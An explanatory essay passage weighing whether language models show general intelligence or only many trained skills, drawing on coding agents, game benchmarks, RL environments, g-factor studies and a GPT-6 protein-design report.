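Language models have learned to program extremely well, which seems to count against the position paper's argument. According to NYU Tandon, the paper treats programming as a kind of game, with clear rules, well-defined goals and immediate feedback from debugging and tests. Models have mastered it because developers trained them on it so heavily, and their abilities remain limited outside such orderly domains.

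In November, Togelius (2026) wrote in *Advice for young researchers* that AI agents are now "in some senses, superhuman" at both coding and mathematics, though two years earlier they were mediocre at coding and terrible at mathematics. An agent can also turn a research idea into a finished paper. In his experience, the paper is usually solid but boring, with good experimental statistics and terrible writing, and is roughly equal to what used to be a respectable first paper from a PhD student.

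The unevenness fits his theory rather well, because a program can check whether an agent's experiment ran and whether the statistics are right, but not whether its paper is dull. However, research as a whole is not a well-behaved game, and writing a respectable first paper takes more than "limited" ability.

A bigger difficulty is that programming differs from other games in what a player can do with it. AlphaGo's skill at Go was useless for checkers. A model that can program can write a simulator for a game it has just met, search inside it, and keep the code for the next level, as the models in Schema did. Luo and colleagues report another example, from Minecraft. Four agents running Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote 2,783 programs and killed the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent, in about 27 hours from a random starting world. (It was a single run on Easy difficulty, and the agents used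 a software library made for Minecraft bots instead of the screen and keyboard.)

Even if models learned programming as one narrow skill, it is useful for other tasks when someone can turn them into programs. This works for a grid puzzle, but much less well for judging a stranger's mood.

In *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* (2016), an early version of the argument, Togelius wrote that an AI able to play almost any video game and create a wide variety of them would be intelligent by any reasonable standard. Models have made more progress on creating games than on playing them. An Anthropic engineer reported that Claude Fable 5.2 produced the first version of Saltline, a first-person shooter that runs in a browser, from one prompt in about eight hours. This doesn't show whether the model could play Saltline well in real time.

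### Training on thousands of tasks

*Deep Learning for Video Game Playing* (2017), a survey that Togelius co-wrote, made the then-common argument that a system has to train on many different tasks to learn generally intelligent behaviour. Developers have since trained models on such a wide range of tasks that it has raised a new concern that a model may look general because its training included something close to every test. *Measuring General Intelligence* (2025), the paper that introduced gg-bench, notes that many tasks once seen as tests of generalization to new domains are now in the training data.

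A little arithmetic shows why a high average score can't settle the matter. Suppose a model passes 90% of tasks that resemble its training and 10% of tasks that don't. If a share c of the test resembles the training, then

score = 0.9 × c + 0.1 × (1 − c)

When c is 0.9, a tenth of the test is unfamiliar. The model passes 90% of the familiar tasks and 10% of the unfamiliar ones, so it scores 82% overall. A second model that passes 82% of tasks of every kind gets the same score, even though it does slightly worse on the familiar tasks and far better on the unfamiliar ones.

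Much of the new training takes place in reinforcement learning environments. An environment is a small simulated workplace, such as a copy of a web shop, with a task (buy a pair of socks) and a program that checks whether the model succeeded. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents* (2025) quotes a founder who compared building one to "creating a very boring video game". It also cites a report by The Information that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Companies publish few details of what they end up buying.

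The Chinese company DeepSeek is a partial exception. Its December 2025 report on the model DeepSeek-V3.2 describes more than 1,800 environments that AI agents generated automatically, and tests whether training in them transfers to other tasks. DeepSeek trained a version of the model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, using only these generated tasks. That version's scores rose substantially on three public tests of using software tools. Another version, whose reinforcement learning had covered only programming and web search, did not improve on the same tests.

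The evidence is mixed. Practice on generated tasks carried over to tests made by other people, but those tests were fairly similar to the generated tasks, which also involved calling software tools. Practice on programming and search did not help, which suggests that skill at coding doesn't transfer by itself, at least to tasks where the model isn't writing programs.

The evidence from games is similar. *Lmgame Bench* reports that a small Qwen model with 7 billion weights improved on other tasks after only 200 training steps of practice on Sokoban and Tetris. Luo and colleagues describe Player-1, which trained on 6,044 recordings of play and then by reinforcement learning in sixteen synthetic environments. It succeeded in 38.33% of the tasks in a Minecraft test, compared with 12.63% for its best rival, though that comparison doesn't separate the effects of the recordings and the environments.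 In the study with 120 training configurations, more variety helped with related worlds but did little for distant ones.

None of these experiments used a frontier model. A much larger model might transfer more from the same training to other kinds of tasks, or it might have already seen so much that hardly any unfamiliar tasks are left to test it on.

### Whether test scores share one factor

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarize this pattern with a general factor, g. The simplest version for language models is

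score of model i on test j = λⱼ × gᵢ + remainder

where gᵢ is the model's general level and λⱼ, the test's loading, is how strongly the test depends on that level. If all scores are on a standard scale and the remainders are unrelated, two tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Researchers look for one set of loadings that reproduces all the correlations at once.

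David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024). They found strong evidence for a general factor, along with a narrower one for knowledge, reading and writing. Models with more weights scored higher on both, though the gains shrank as models grew. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), by Ryan Burnell and colleagues, covered 29 models and 27 tasks and found that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) fitted the scores better than one.

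A common factor in test scores is much weaker evidence for a single ability than it seems. In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that one can appear even when no general ability exists. Suppose every model has 1,000 unrelated skills, and each test draws on 400 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 160 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 160 ÷ 400 = 0.4. A factor analysis of these scores will produce a general factor, g, that reflects only the overlap between tests.

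A company with more money usually improves its language model's programming, mathematics and reading at the same time, by buying more of everything that goes into training. Comparing cheap models with expensive ones will then produce a strong common factor in their test scores, whether the improvements have one cause or many. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the factor they found reflects intelligence or mostly achievement, meaning what a model has already learned.

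Games fit the single-factor picture loosely. *Lmgame Bench* compared 13 models and found that individual games were associated with particular abilities, such as Ace Attorney, a courtroom game, with language, and Super Mario Bros. and Candy Crush with physics. With only 13 models, however, two unrelated tests will have a correlation above 0.55 or below −0.55 about one time in twenty, so some of these associations could be due to chance.

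Chess is a clearer exception. GPT-5.5 was among the best models of spring 2026 in most respects, but its chess rating was about that of a program that moves at random, more than 1,200 points below a model from 2023. Its general ability wasn't enough to make it good at chess, and the most likely explanation for the gap is that the two models had practised different things.

### Protein design with some specialized help

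Outside games, one of the better recent cases for general ability comes from biology. Designing a protein that binds to a chosen target, a common first step towards a drug, is usually done with models trained on protein structures and sequences. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design such proteins by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding across five targets.

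About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). Even this low rate is useful, because a laboratory can test many designs. If each had an independent 11% chance, 20 designs would give about a 90% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.89²⁰). To judge the model, though, one would want to know how often an ordinary specialized system's designs bind to the same five targets.

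Specialized models also helped supply the sequences and choose which candidates to test. This resembles a language model playing Tidewalk with a route finder, and the same test applies. The first step is to measure how far the success rate falls without the specialized models, and the second is to restore them and replace GPT-6 with a simple script. If the script did nearly as well, the achievement would be due mostly to the specialized tools. We also can't tell from the result how much protein design GPT-6 had practised, or how many papers on it were in its training data.

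Even so, the model that designed these proteins is very different from AlphaGo. It also plays games, writes programs and holds conversations, and it can use specialist tools when it needs them. A person who could do all this would count as versatile, regardless of how they were taught.

### An experiment that could separate the two views

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) that frontier language models already deserved to be called general because they handled a huge range of topics and tasks, including some their developers never had in mind. Togelius and his colleagues are the clearest recent proponents of the opposing view, that the models have many trained skills and fail outside them. In March, the ARC Prize Foundation similarly described language models as bound to task-specific training, a few months before models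 completed the foundation's own test.

The two views are partly compatible, because training on many tasks could produce a general ability to learn. It did so on a small scale for DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, and a human childhood arguably does the same. But the views lead to different predictions about tasks further from the training. A model with only a collection of skills should succeed much less often once a task has no close relative in that collection, while a model with general ability should decline slowly and make up some of the loss with a little practice.

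Disguising a familiar task is an easy way to look for the drop in performance. When Rada and Lisý retold tic-tac-toe as a story, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named the game even less often than in the number version, but its share of optimal moves fell much less. This favours general ability. However, the models had different weaknesses, and none was common to all models and disguises, so a single explanation is hard to support. A disguised game also keeps the structure of the original.

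A developer could run a much better experiment by training two copies of the same model and leaving one family of tasks out of the second copy's training. For ARC-AGI-3, that family would be every grid puzzle and every game with hidden rules. Both copies would then play the secret games with the same harness. If the first copy scored near 100% and the second only a few per cent, the high scores would mostly reflect practice on similar games. If the second copy scored only a few points lower than the first, the skill must have come from elsewhere in the training and would be hard to call task-specific.

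No developer seems to have published such an experiment for a frontier model, and nobody outside the companies has the training data or the money to run one. The closest published work is DeepSeek's comparison, which is smaller in scale and involves tool use instead of games.
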